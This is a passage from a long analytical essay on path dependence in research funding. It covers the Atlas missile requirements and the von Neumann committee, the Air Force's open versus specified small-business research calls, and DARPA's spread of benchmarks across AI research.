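The warhead also had to survive its fall through the atmosphere. In tests, sharp cone-shaped warheads absorbed so much heat that they melted. When Major General John Sessums urged a panel of the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board to back ballistic missiles in 1950, its members laughed him out of the room and asked whether he was trying to sell them a meteorite. *USAF's Ballistic Missiles* (Schwiebert, 1964) based the story on Sessums's own account. In the summer of 1952 Julian Allen, an engineer at a government aeronautics laboratory in California, found that a blunt nose would work better, because the shock wave it pushes ahead of it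 carries much of the heat into the air.

On 1 November 1952 the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb, which exploded with the force of 10.4 million tons of TNT. The device weighed 82 tons, far too much for any missile or aircraft, but physicists were already designing lighter ones that used solid fuel.

A committee of the Scientific Advisory Board took account of this within two months. In December 1952 the committee, chaired by Clark Millikan, an aeronautics professor at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), recommended cutting the warhead to 3,000 pounds and relaxing the accuracy requirement to one mile. But the programme stayed slow. The Air Staff, the headquarters officers in Washington, wanted to test one component at a time and gave Atlas a fairly low priority. They did not approve a development plan until October 1953.

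### The von Neumann committee

Trevor Gardner, a civilian, pushed for a second review. He was a 37-year-old businessman who had joined the new Eisenhower administration as the Air Force secretary's special assistant for research and development. In March 1953 von Neumann and the physicist Edward Teller told the Scientific Advisory Board that by 1960 a hydrogen bomb could weigh less than a ton and explode with the force of a million tons of TNT, or one megaton. Bernard Schriever, an Air Force colonel in the audience, saw what this meant for missiles. He visited von Neumann at Princeton to make sure he had understood, and Gardner made the same trip twelve days later.

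Gardner proposed an independent committee on strategic missiles. The Air Staff wanted the Scientific Advisory Board to do the work, but Gardner got his way in October 1953. Von Neumann chaired the new group, officially the Strategic Missiles Evaluation Committee but better known by its code name, Teapot. Three of the other ten members, including Millikan, came from Caltech, and the rest came from Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Bell Labs, Bendix Aviation, Hughes Aircraft and a new company called Ramo-Wooldridge. Gardner asked them to evaluate the Air Force's long-range missiles in light of the hydrogen bomb. The committee split into three groups, one each for Snark, Navaho and Atlas, and von Neumann led the Atlas group.

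The committee reported on 10 February 1954. It advised the Air Force to speed up Atlas and set much easier requirements for it:

| | Convair's contract, January 1951 | Millikan's committee, December 1952 | Von Neumann's committee, February 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead weight | 8,000 pounds | 3,000 pounds | possibly as little as 1,500 pounds |
| Accuracy | 1,500 feet | 1 mile | 2 to 3 nautical miles |

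A more powerful bomb can miss by more and still do the same damage. The distance $r$ at which an explosion causes a given level of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of its power, $W$:

$$\frac{r_{\text{new}}}{r_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{W_{\text{new}}}{W_{\text{old}}}\right)^{1/3}$$

A one-megaton warhead was about 50 times as powerful as the atomic warhead first planned for Atlas, so it would do the same damage about 3.7 times as far away. The allowed miss could therefore grow from 1,500 feet to about 5,500 feet, or roughly the mile that Millikan's committee had allowed. But the von Neumann committee allowed a miss eight to twelve times the original limit. To do the same damage at even two nautical miles, the low end of that range, the new warhead would have needed more than 500 times the power of the old one. The hydrogen bomb therefore explains only part of the change. The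 committee also seems to have accepted less damage to each target, which suggests that the old accuracy requirement was stricter than necessary for a weapon meant for cities.

The lighter warhead also made the missile much easier to build. Schriever later told Congress that a missile designed in 1951 would have weighed a million pounds and needed seven engines. The Atlas that eventually flew weighed a quarter as much and had three engines.

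Besides changing the requirements, the committee called for a "radical reorganization" of the programme. It wanted a new agency to take over management of Atlas from Convair, and thought the missile could be in service within six to eight years. It also warned that the Soviet Union might be ahead, though it had little intelligence to support this.

Bair writes that Gardner stacked the committee with people who already favoured ballistic missiles, and Gardner himself recalled picking members who might sway sceptical officers. The committee also relied on a prediction of the light hydrogen bomb made by its own chairman, von Neumann, who had chaired the Advisory Board panel that endorsed the prediction in October 1953. Better evidence came from a series of test explosions in the Pacific, beginning on 1 March 1954, three weeks after the report, which showed that light hydrogen bombs would work.

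### From advice to orders

Gardner quickly turned the report into a plan to spend $1.5 billion on Atlas over five years. The Air Force's top commanders endorsed the plan in March, partly because they feared the Army would take over long-range missiles if they refused. On 14 May, White, by then vice chief of staff, gave Atlas the Air Force's highest development priority and ordered the service to build it as fast as the technology allowed.

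LeMay objected strongly. He doubted the missile would ever be reliable and thought the money would do more good spent on his bombers. White, unusually for an Air Force general, had spent much of his early career as a military attaché and flown little, so less of his own standing depended on bombers. He later said that the missile build-up was bad for the traditional Air Force but vital for the country.

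LeMay's allies could still influence the commands that had to carry out White's order. In June, LeMay helped his former deputy, Thomas Power, become head of the research and development command, which would normally have run Atlas. But Schriever took charge of the missile through a new office in California, the Western Development Division. The office was formally part of Power's command, but it had its own budget and worked alongside an independent contracting office. Power complained that he would have to answer for a programme he could not control. Air & Space Forces Magazine presents the new office as White's response to Power's appointment. However, White's order in May had already provided for the office, so he probably wanted to keep Atlas outside the ordinary chain of command regardless of who headed it.

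This protection mattered because the opposition continued. In 1955 LeMay proposed cancelling as many missile programmes as necessary to pay for more bombers. Gardner resigned in 1956 in disgust at budget cuts, but the Atlas programme survived. It made its first successful flight in December 1957, and the missile entered service in September 1959.

### The adviser that got the job

Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge had recently left Hughes Aircraft to start their own company. Both sat on von Neumann's committee, and Gardner also hired their firm to give the committee technical support. He had considered MIT, Caltech and RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, but rejected all three because they were already too close to the Air Force. After the committee recommended taking management of Atlas away from Convair, the Air Force put Ramo-Wooldridge in charge of the programme's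 technical direction.

Ramo-Wooldridge therefore got a large job created by advice it had helped prepare. The Air Force tried to limit the conflict of interest by barring the company from bidding for other Air Force work developing or building missiles or their components. The ban stopped the company from steering that work to itself, but could not undo any influence the company had already had on the report.

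The conflict of interest weakens the committee's advice on management more than its technical findings. RAND called for the same 1,500-pound warhead and a looser accuracy requirement in a report dated two days earlier. RAND's researcher had briefed the committee in December, so the two reports were not fully independent, but RAND did not stand to run the programme. The recommendation to replace Convair had no comparable support. Aircraft companies resented the arrangement and said it was delaying the missile, which Schriever denied. They also had an interest in the outcome, since the traditional system would have put one of them in charge.

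### Attachment or technical difficulty?

Gainor's explanation works best for the years before 1952. Many people with no loyalty to bombers also thought that ballistic missiles could wait. A scientific survey for the Air Force in 1945, led by the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán, concluded that ballistic missiles were still far off and that developing pilotless jet aircraft was the way to reach them. Schwiebert, himself an Air Force historian, uses this to reject the charge that pilots would not listen to scientists. President Truman and the industrialist he put in charge of missiles in 1950 gave priority to shooting down Soviet bombers.

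In the Soviet Union, the army's artillery branch ran ballistic missiles and had no bombers to protect. Gainor points out that Soviet leaders approved their first intercontinental missile, the R-7, on 20 May 1954, six days after White's order. If American pilots had been the main obstacle, the Soviet Union should have started much earlier. The comparison isn't perfect, since Stalin also cared more about bombers than missiles.

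The Soviet R-7 missile also suggests what the United States might have gained by starting with a heavy warhead. Its designers expected a hydrogen bomb to weigh five or six tons and built a rocket large enough to carry one. The R-7 launched the first satellite in 1957, but it was so hard to operate as a weapon that the Soviet Union built only six launch pads for it. The United States had 123 Atlas missiles in service by the end of 1962.

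Beard's explanation is stronger from late 1951. Gainor accepts that the Air Staff stalled after Convair finished its study that September, even though the Air Force's research command was asking to go faster. LeMay kept objecting after the hydrogen bomb had solved the problem of weak warheads. When Schriever told him that Atlas could carry one megaton, LeMay compared it to a firecracker and told him to come back with something bigger. Since a fiftyfold increase in power did not end LeMay's objection, it probably had another source.

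Beard goes further and calls the hydrogen bomb a "false issue", because light atomic bombs already seemed feasible in 1948. Gainor replies that a light atomic bomb would still have needed great accuracy, and that Beard relied too much on Truman's memoirs for the history of nuclear weapons. Gainor seems right about accuracy, because a lighter bomb allows a smaller rocket but only a more powerful bomb makes up for poor aim.

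Records of how the Air Force set the 1,500-foot requirement would do the most to settle the dispute. The requirement was a real technical obstacle if analysts calculated it from the damage an atomic bomb would do to particular targets. If officers instead based it on what they expected of bombers, the obstacle was partly a product of the attachment that Beard describes. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie thought the requirement was too strict and that the preference for bombers may have shaped it. Some of the evidence remains unavailable, because Beard drew on a classified Air Force history that Gainor mostly could not see.

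It would also help to know whether officers held Snark to the same standard as Atlas. In September 1953 guidance was still Snark's main unsolved problem, yet it had received far more money than Atlas. This could have been reasonable, because a winged missile did not need such powerful rockets or have to survive a fall from space. But if officers excused poor guidance in Snark and cited it against Atlas, that would support Beard's view.

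On the present evidence, technical difficulty explains most of the wait, and attachment to bombers probably added a year or two at the end. Only that added delay looks like a remediable error. By August 1952 officers in the research command were already planning for a 3,000-pound warhead, and their superiors could have given Atlas more money. But some caution was reasonable until von Neumann's panel confirmed the prediction of a light bomb in October 1953. The Air Force approved Gardner's plan five months later.

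### Rechecking a requirement

The bomber's supporters did not need to show that it was better than a ballistic missile, because the requirements for a heavy warhead and near-perfect aim ruled out the missile before anyone compared the two. Those requirements had been based on what atomic bombs could do, and they did not change automatically when the bombs improved. Von Neumann's committee could reopen the choice by checking whether the requirements still made sense, which was much easier than persuading bomber pilots that their aircraft were obsolete.

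Changing course this way is possible when new information comes from outside work on the neglected option. In Cowan's model, people who give up on a method learn nothing more about it. The Air Force had almost stopped working on ballistic missiles, but physicists kept improving bombs for other reasons, and their results changed the requirements for a missile. A funder that has turned down a research approach could similarly write down the assumption behind the decision and check it whenever a neighbouring field produces new results.

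Rechecking the numbers was not enough by itself. Millikan's committee had already relaxed both requirements in 1952, but the Air Staff went on at much the same pace. Better information explains some of the difference between 1952 and 1954, because the forecast of a light warhead was firmer by 1954. But Millikan's report had gone to the officers whose plans it questioned, while von Neumann's went to a civilian who wanted to act on it and could reach the Air Force secretary. White then had the authority to overrule LeMay, and Schriever's office had the money and independence to keep going when the argument resumed.

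The change was also easier because the Air Force could add Atlas without first giving up its bombers, which it still flies. The committee let both winged missiles continue. It recommended a simpler Snark and more work on Navaho's rocket engine, which proved useful for Atlas. The Air Force cancelled Navaho in 1957, but Snark lasted until 1961, when the Kennedy administration withdrew it after about two years in service. A one-off review can start work on a neglected option, but ending older programs may require standing rules for review and termination.

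## Specified and open research contracts in the US Air Force

The Air Force's early requirements for Atlas ruled out ballistic missiles until von Neumann's committee rechecked them. A funder sets requirements on a smaller scale whenever it writes a call for research proposals. If the call specifies a technology, a firm with a different idea cannot propose it under that call. In May 2018 the Air Force began issuing a second kind of call, under which small firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force could use. It also kept issuing the original kind, so researchers could compare the two.

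In *Opening up Military Innovation* (2024), Howell, Rathje and colleagues measured how each kind of award affected the firms that won it. The study, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025, includes an estimate of lock-in, meaning how much one award raises a firm's chance of winning more from the same programme.

### The small-business programme

Congress created the Small Business Innovation Research programme in 1982. It requires federal agencies with large research budgets to reserve 3.2% of what they spend on outside research for firms with up to 500 employees. A Phase 1 award pays a firm to test whether an idea is feasible, and a larger Phase 2 award pays for a prototype. After that, the firm needs a private customer or a government contract from another budget. Howell and colleagues therefore treat a later military contract outside the programme as the sign that the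 armed forces have adopted a firm's technology.

The older calls, termed "conventional" in the study, specify what the Air Force wants. One asked for a durable, electrically conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. An open call does not specify a technology, and leaves the firm to find a possible military use for what it makes. A specified Phase 1 award was worth about $150,000 over nine months, and an open one about $50,000 over three.

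The Air Force introduced open calls partly because the same firms kept winning. In the mid-1990s about 35% of the Defense Department's Phase 1 money went to firms that had won no award from the department in the previous three years. By the 2010s the share going to such firms had fallen to between 20% and 25%. Critics call firms that depend on these awards "SBIR mills", after the Small Business Innovation Research programme.

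From 2011 to 2020, 22 firms each won at least 50 Phase 2 awards across the government, according to a count cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025). They made up less than 1% of the winners but received 10% of the Phase 2 money. The think tank CSIS, in *SBIR and STTR Reauthorization and the Future of Small Business Innovation* (2026), takes the small number of these firms as a sign that concern about them may be overstated. Their share of the money seems a better guide to how much they leave for others.

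Neither figure shows how much of this is lock-in. A firm may win fifty awards because it is the best at something the military keeps needing, and some frequent winners have built up expertise that an agency would struggle to find elsewhere. Separating lock-in from merit requires knowing how often the same firm would have won later awards if it had lost the first one.

### Comparing firms on either side of the cutoff

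Howell and colleagues could estimate this because of how the Air Force chose winners, which was the same for both kinds of call:

1. Government evaluators independently scored each proposal on its technology, its team and its commercial potential, which included sales to the government.
2. The Air Force added up the three scores and ranked the proposals within each competition.
3. It made awards from the top down until the money for that competition ran out.

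Suppose four firms score 84, 79, 78 and 70, and there is money for two awards. The evaluators rated the firms with 79 and 78 almost equally, but only one gets an award. One such pair is weak evidence about the effect of winning, because luck also affects what happens to each firm afterwards. Over hundreds of competitions the luck should average out, and any remaining difference between firms just above and just below the cutoff is probably an effect of winning. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

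The method would fail if evaluators could raise a favoured firm above the cutoff. That would have been difficult, because the budget set the cutoff and no evaluator controlled all three scores. For 81% of applicants, at least one score conflicted with the result, as when a loser scored higher on one criterion than the weakest winner. Howell and colleagues also found no unusual cluster of firms just above the cutoff. Winners and losers near it had similar ages, sizes and records before they applied.

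Their main sample contains 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme. Of these, 1,227 answered specified calls and 1,056 answered open ones. In simplified form, the equation they estimated is

$$Y = \beta_1 A + \beta_2 (A \times O) + \text{controls} + \text{error}.$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if a firm later achieved a given outcome, such as a patent, and 0 otherwise. $A$ is 1 if the firm won its competition, and $O$ is 1 if the call was open. The controls account for the firm's score and rank and for differences between competitions. The effect of a specified award is $\beta_1$, and the effect of an open award is $\beta_1 + \beta_2$. For later military contracts, $\beta_1$ was −8.6 percentage points and $\beta_2$ was 20.0, so an open award raised a firm's chance of getting one by 11.4 points.

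### What the awards changed

The table gives the results up to January 2023, at least three years after the last award. Effects are in percentage points.

| Later outcome | Share of all firms in the sample | Effect of a specified award | Effect of an open award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the programme | 16.6% | −8.6 | +11.4 |
| Venture capital investment | 9.2% | −0.6 | +11.8 |
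| Patent | 11.2% | −8.7 | +8.9 |
| Patent drawing on an unusually wide range of fields | 3.6% | −1.4 | +7.0 |
| Two or more further awards from the programme | 3.1% | +9.3 | −0.7 |

An open award made all four kinds of outside success more likely. A specified award had no positive effect on any of them but raised the chance of winning more awards from the programme.

The individual estimates are imprecise. The estimated loss of military contracts after a specified award could easily be due to chance, yet it accounts for 8.6 points of the 20-point gap between the two kinds of award. It is therefore safer to conclude that open awards helped and specified ones did not than that specified awards did harm.

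The lock-in estimate is also uncertain. The estimated increase of 9.3 points is three times the sample average, but its standard error is 5.0 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to an increase of about 19 points. Among the 811 firms within two places of a cutoff, the estimate falls to 6.2 points and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

Better evidence comes from the years before open calls began. Using 14,743 proposals from 2003 to 2016, Howell and colleagues found that a specified award raised the chance of at least two further awards by 5.7 percentage points (standard error 1.7), about a quarter of the 24% average. This effect may be smaller relative to the average partly because the sample includes firms that had won before. Specified awards had no positive effect on outside contracts, venture capital or patents in those years either, so their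 poor results after 2017 can't be due to open calls drawing away the best projects.

Winning once makes a firm more likely to win again, even when evaluators had rated it almost the same as a firm that lost, which is evidence of increasing returns among suppliers. Howell and colleagues suggest that reputation or dedicated staff may explain the effect, but they did not test these explanations. They also did not measure the cost to the Air Force of switching suppliers, so the study shows how lock-in could build up but not how hard it would be to reverse.

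Open calls may have looked free of lock-in because they were new. In 2020 nearly all of their applicants had won nothing from the Air Force programme in the previous three years, compared with about 60% of applicants to specified calls in 2019. But open calls had existed for only two years by then, which gave few firms time to become regular winners. The final results, from January 2023, still cover less than five years after the first open call.

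### Open calls or different firms?

Open calls attracted different firms. Almost 10% of their applicants had already raised venture capital, compared with about 2% of applicants to specified calls, and fewer had held military contracts. Comparing winners with losers within each competition removes these differences from the estimated effect of an award. But open awards might still have worked better only because these firms were better able to use them.

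Adjusting for firms' age, size and field of technology barely changed the results. When Howell and colleagues split the sample by age, younger firms accounted for the gain in venture capital. The advantage of open awards in winning military contracts was larger among older firms (29 points) than among younger ones (16 points), so that advantage did not depend on bringing in start-ups.

They also looked at 507 firms that had applied to a specified call before 2018 and later applied to an open one. Winning the open award raised these firms' chance of an outside military contract by 16.4 percentage points but had no clear effect on further awards from the programme. Firms accustomed to specified calls could therefore benefit from open ones, though the firms that tried an open call may have been those that already had a suitable idea.

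The most useful test for other funders compares the specified calls with one another, as they varied widely in breadth. Howell and colleagues used software to turn each proposal's summary into a list of numbers representing its wording. They used these numbers to measure how much the proposals for each call differed, and counted calls with more varied proposals as broader. They then compared the broadest third of calls with the rest, using 19,494 proposals from 2003 to 2019.

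Winning under a broad call raised a firm's chance of a patent by 7.4 percentage points more than winning under a narrow one, and its chance of a highly cited patent by 6.4 points more. The advantage in military contracts was similar in size but less certain, and there was no clear difference in venture capital. The test measures a call's breadth by the replies it drew, so a narrow call that many firms misunderstood would wrongly count as broad.

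Broad calls did not reduce lock-in, however. Winning a broad call raised a firm's chance of further awards at least as much as winning a narrow one, though the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a modest difference. Breadth may therefore explain part of the gain in invention, but not why winners of open calls didn't become repeat winners. Two plausible reasons are that open calls were new and that the firms already had commercial business.

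### Limits of the evidence

The design compares firms near the cutoff, so its results apply most directly to proposals that barely won or barely lost. Howell and colleagues think the results apply more widely, because the effect was not significantly different for the top 15% of winners. The main sample also contains only six open competitions, against 328 specified ones, so something unusual in one or two of the six could have affected the results for many firms.

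Venture capital is an imperfect measure of public value because investors back firms they expect to become profitable. A coating that only the Air Force needs may be valuable to the public without attracting investors. Patents have a similar bias toward products with a market. Later military contracts are a fairer test of specified calls, which exist to meet military needs, but specified awards did not increase those contracts either. However, the study counts any outside contract worth more than $50,000, whether or not it involves the technology that the award paid for. It also does not measure whether the equipment worked or was worth its price.

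Two of the authors also had ties to the Air Force, which they were studying. Rathje worked for it, and Howell served as an unpaid government employee to carry out the research. The fixed rule for choosing winners partly protects against bias because it gives researchers less freedom to choose which firms to compare.

### A partial return to specified calls

The study helped make the case for open calls, a format the Air Force has since narrowed. In 2021 the service was aiming to spend 80% of its small-business research money through open calls, and in 2022 Congress required every part of the Defense Department with a small-business research programme to issue at least one a year. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, found that open calls produced 41% of the department's awards in fiscal year 2023.

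The programme's legal authority expired on 30 September 2025. Senator Joni Ernst wanted reforms before any renewal, while Senator Edward Markey wanted to extend the programme for a year first. Agencies could not issue new calls for six months. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026), on 13 April 2026 President Trump signed a renewal that lasts until September 2031.

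One bill would have barred any firm that had already received more than $75 million from the programme and its sister scheme for joint work with universities. Congress took a milder approach in the *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act*, which requires each agency to limit how many proposals a firm can submit from fiscal year 2027. Agencies may set the limit per year, per solicitation (a batch of calls issued together) or per call. The Air Force will allow each firm one proposal per call. Firms can still compete in every call that suits them, so the limit will probably do little to reduce repeat winning.

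The act also allows awards of up to $30 million to firms that have won a Phase 2 award. This favours previous winners, but they must match the money with new private investment or government funds from outside Phases 1 and 2, which would be difficult for a firm funded only by the programme.

The Air Force made a larger change by replacing its traditional open calls with "focused" ones, which name a military need and accept different ways of meeting it. AFWERX, the office that runs the Air Force's small-business programme, announced this in *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Q&A* (2026). It also expects to issue fewer open calls and to have a smaller budget for 2026. AFWERX was already advertising a focused open call in May 2025, before the programme lapsed.

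AFWERX is also grouping related technologies into cohorts, each tied to a particular military need. Its director, Colonel Nathan Stuckey, says the cohorts match companies to confirmed demand and clear sources of later funding (Clouse, 2026, *AFWERX, SpaceWERX open new SBIR/STTR solicitations following reauthorization*). This is reasonable, because a firm with a good product still needs a buyer. Like the focused calls, though, the cohorts start from needs the service has already identified. Howell and colleagues found that traditional open calls were already leading to more military contracts, and they suggest this was partly because firms brought technologies that the military did not know it could use. Given the results for broad specified calls, focused calls may keep some of that benefit, but the study did not test focused calls.

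The change will be hard to track by counting calls labelled "open". GAO found that at three agencies, more than a third of the calls labelled conventional were as broad as other agencies' open ones.

The Air Force's choice of format was much easier to reverse than the choice of a reactor or a missile. Specified calls had lasted for decades, although the National Science Foundation makes all its small-business awards through open calls. The Air Force could try open calls without ending the specified ones, and could narrow them again within eight years, because it controlled the wording. Switching earlier would have been easy too, but nobody had good evidence that open calls would suit a military buyer until the Air Force tried them.

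### Grants with no later buyer

An open award had large effects for $50,000 and three months' work. Howell and colleagues attribute them mainly to the chance it gave a firm to show that its product had a military use. This could lead to much larger contracts, and investors were more willing to back a firm that had a large customer in view. A charity that funds research for the public benefit usually has no such contracts to offer, so it should not expect similar gains from making its calls for proposals open.

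The finding that broad calls were better than narrow ones at producing patents may apply more widely, because it concerns inventions rather than sales. But the firms were still working for a funder that might later buy from them. Academic researchers have different reasons to pursue an original idea, and peer reviewers may be less willing to support one.

Open calls could also leave a research field more locked in than specified calls would. Applicants are free of the funder's requirements, but their skills, tools and reputations are still tied to their existing work. The Air Force drew proposals from firms in many industries, so it received varied ideas. In a small field where most people trained in the same methods, an open call may bring in more of the same work. Myers found that scientists need substantial funding to change topic even slightly. This suggests that an AI safety funder who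 knows of a neglected approach may do better to name it and pay people to move to it.

Any funder that scores proposals could repeat this comparison. It would need to keep the names and scores of rejected applicants, then spend several years tracking the applicants who narrowly won or lost. If winning a grant raises the chance of another from the same funder but doesn't improve the research or increase its use, repeat funding is probably reinforcing itself without much benefit. The funder would need a measure of success that it does not control, such as whether other groups use the results. It would also need many decisions to compare. Even with 2,283 firms, the main estimate of lock-in was barely distinguishable from zero, so a funder making a few dozen grants a year would have to pool its records with other funders' records or wait a long time.

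## How a military funder made benchmarks the measure of AI research

The Air Force could narrow its open calls within eight years because it alone wrote them. A funder's choice is harder to reverse once researchers adopt it themselves. In the late 1980s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began judging speech recognition projects by their scores on a shared test. Other researchers, including some DARPA did not fund, adopted the practice, and benchmarks became the main way of judging work in AI.

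Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that benchmarks then helped deep learning crowd out rival methods. Deep learning trains neural networks, which are layers of simple connected units whose settings adjust to fit examples. The evidence that AI research is locked in to benchmarks is stronger than the evidence that benchmarks locked it in to deep learning.

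### From funding people to funding scores

For decades DARPA gave a few leading AI researchers large grants with few conditions. J. C. R. Licklider, who headed its early computing programme, preferred to fund people rather than projects. Groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon received two to three million dollars a year. Programme managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, they judged projects partly by how nervous the speakers looked.

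Most of these groups worked on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules. Programs that solved puzzles this way often failed on larger problems. In the late 1980s the market for rule-based "expert systems" collapsed, and much of the research funding disappeared too. Speech recognition already had a poor reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared its appeal to funders to that of schemes for turning water into petrol.

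In 1985 the DARPA programme manager Allen Sears proposed a competition to show the agency what it was getting for its money. Teams would transcribe recordings they had never heard, and the team that got the most words right would win the grant. Charles Wayne, another programme manager, ran the first contest in 1987. The company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recordings which sounds tend to follow one another, and narrowly beat Carnegie Mellon's rule-based system. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical model won easily.

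Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, but linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering", according to John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's models. The contest gave DARPA a reason to back the models regardless of what linguists thought.

This arrangement became known as the common task framework. Every team works on the same task with the same data, and a neutral body scores the results on data the teams have not seen. For DARPA, that body was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian government agency. Some researchers resented the loss of freedom, and one compared it to being back in first grade. But *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes laboratories that began testing their own systems every hour, and some that joined the evaluations without DARPA funding.

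Researchers were sharing tests before DARPA made them a norm. In the early 1960s Bill Highleyman, an engineer at Bell Labs, helped collect 1,800 handwritten characters from 50 people and offered copies to other laboratories by post. One published method recognised 78.4% of the characters in its creators' own test but only 19.6% of Highleyman's. He called his dataset a temporary and incomplete standard. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) point out in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that DARPA had the money to establish shared tests as the norm.

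The practice soon spread beyond speech. In 1992 DARPA and NIST began an annual conference on searching text, and in 1993 Bell Labs researchers released MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that became a standard test of computer vision. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, and more than 50,000 people took part. Koch and Peterson write that, over time, a record score became almost a requirement for publishing at the leading machine learning conferences.

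### What a score can show

A benchmark score is usually an average error over a set of test examples:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_i$ is a test example such as a photograph, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and $\ell$ is the penalty for the model's answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a model that mislabels 80 of 1,000 photographs has an error of 8%.

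According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, this number is a good estimate of the model's error on new photographs if the model was built without the test data, the test photographs are independent draws from the same source as the new ones, and there are plenty of them. With 1,000 test photographs, random sampling typically shifts an 8% error by about 0.9 percentage points, so a rival model with an error of 7.5% may be no better.

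Concluding that computers are getting better at recognising images in general also requires evidence that the photographs represent the wider task. The score cannot provide that evidence, because it comes entirely from those photographs.

### How a benchmark organises a field

Early AI researchers disagreed about what intelligence was, and so about what counted as progress. A benchmark let them compete on a narrower goal without settling that question. It also made results easy to compare. In a 2022 AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research*, Bernard Koch estimated that perhaps five graduate students might be able to assess a given paper in detail, whereas anyone can read its score.

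Benchmarks also made it easier for newcomers to enter the field. Edward Feigenbaum, who pioneered expert systems, recalled that under DARPA's old system the students of a few leading figures were "in" and others were out. With public data and an agreed score, an unknown team could prove itself by winning. This advantage later shrank as competitive models came to need more computing power than most universities could afford.

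The same rules favour small improvements. If a paper needs a record score, the safest plan is to adjust the current best system. *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper arguing for other ways to judge research, explains why a new approach starts at a disadvantage. An established method comes with years of software, training recipes and well-chosen settings, and researchers must recreate much of this for a new method before its scores mean anything. The established method's advantage is an example of the increasing returns in Arthur's model.

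Researchers get less credit for work that improves something other than the benchmark score. Early machine learning papers often included learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples, so readers could see which methods learned from little data. Koch and Peterson found that tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced these curves. The Netflix contest also scored entries only on accuracy. The winning entry combined 104 algorithms, and Netflix never used it because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

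### Concentration on a few datasets

A researcher choosing a dataset has good reason to pick the one that others already use. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied how far researchers had concentrated on the same datasets. They took their data from Papers With Code, a website that linked machine learning papers to the datasets they used, and grouped the papers by task, such as face recognition. Their analysis of concentration covered 26,691 papers, 133 tasks and 2,063 datasets.

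They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. For $n$ datasets used $x_1, \dots, x_n$ times, with an average of $\bar{x}$ uses, the version they used is

$$G_s = \frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}.$$

By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. Five datasets used 60, 18, 10, 6 and 6 times would give that figure. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. In the example, a rise of about this size would take the leading dataset from 50 of the 100 uses to 60.

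The coefficient can also rise because people create datasets that hardly anyone uses. Adding five datasets with one use each to the example raises the coefficient from 0.60 to 0.76, even though the leading dataset's share of uses falls from 60% to 57%. The trend largely held under other measures, so little-used datasets probably don't explain all of it. Still, concentration can rise without researchers using fewer datasets.

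The figures on borrowing are better evidence that popularity attracts users. The table shows the median across tasks in each area.

| Area | Dataset use that relied on datasets made for another task | Datasets in use that were made for the task itself |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| General methods | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language | 27.4% | 76.0% |

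In a typical task, researchers had made most of the datasets for that task but more often used ones borrowed from other tasks. Only about 7.5% of papers on image generation tested their systems on datasets made for that task. Koch told AIhub that authors may need a widely recognised dataset to give their paper legitimacy, even when they know of a more suitable one. *DataFinder* (2023), which describes a system for recommending datasets, similarly reports that in every field it examined, more than half of the papers that used a public dataset used at least one of the five most popular.

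Koch and colleagues found that datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the dataset uses they counted. This gives those institutions some influence over which problems others work on. The concentration is partly due to cost, since few organisations can afford to collect millions of labelled images or the driving records of autonomous cars.

None of this proves that concentration did harm. Koch said the study measured a risk and did not test whether progress had suffered. Some concentration is also necessary, because research groups need to use the same benchmark to compare their results. A long history of benchmarking does not inevitably narrow a field to a few datasets, since language research was among the first areas to adopt benchmarks, yet it borrowed datasets less and its concentration grew more slowly, if at all.

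### Benchmarks and deep learning

Koch and Peterson based their history on archives and 45 interviews, including some with the DARPA and NIST officials who introduced benchmarks. They also searched 90,000 papers published at 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018 for terms associated with five approaches, and estimated how quickly researchers were publishing on each.

Several approaches were popular at different times in the 1990s and 2000s, including decision trees, which are easy to explain, and support vector machines, which offered mathematical guarantees. All of them were reasonably competitive on accuracy with the data and computers of the time, so researchers could choose between them for other reasons.

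In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet entered the annual contest based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its error rate was more than ten percentage points lower than any rival's. The design closely resembled a 1989 network that had about 10,000 adjustable numbers, but AlexNet's creators trained it on graphics chips, which let them use 60 million. From 2013, publications on deep learning rose sharply, while those on other approaches stayed roughly level and so became a smaller share of the field.

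Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to benchmarks. Larger networks trained on more data reliably scored higher, so researchers who needed high scores had little reason to try anything else. Large technology companies had the most data and computing power, and they preferred dependable improvements to risky new ideas. A scientist at Apple told the interviewers that adding data and computation was the path of least resistance.

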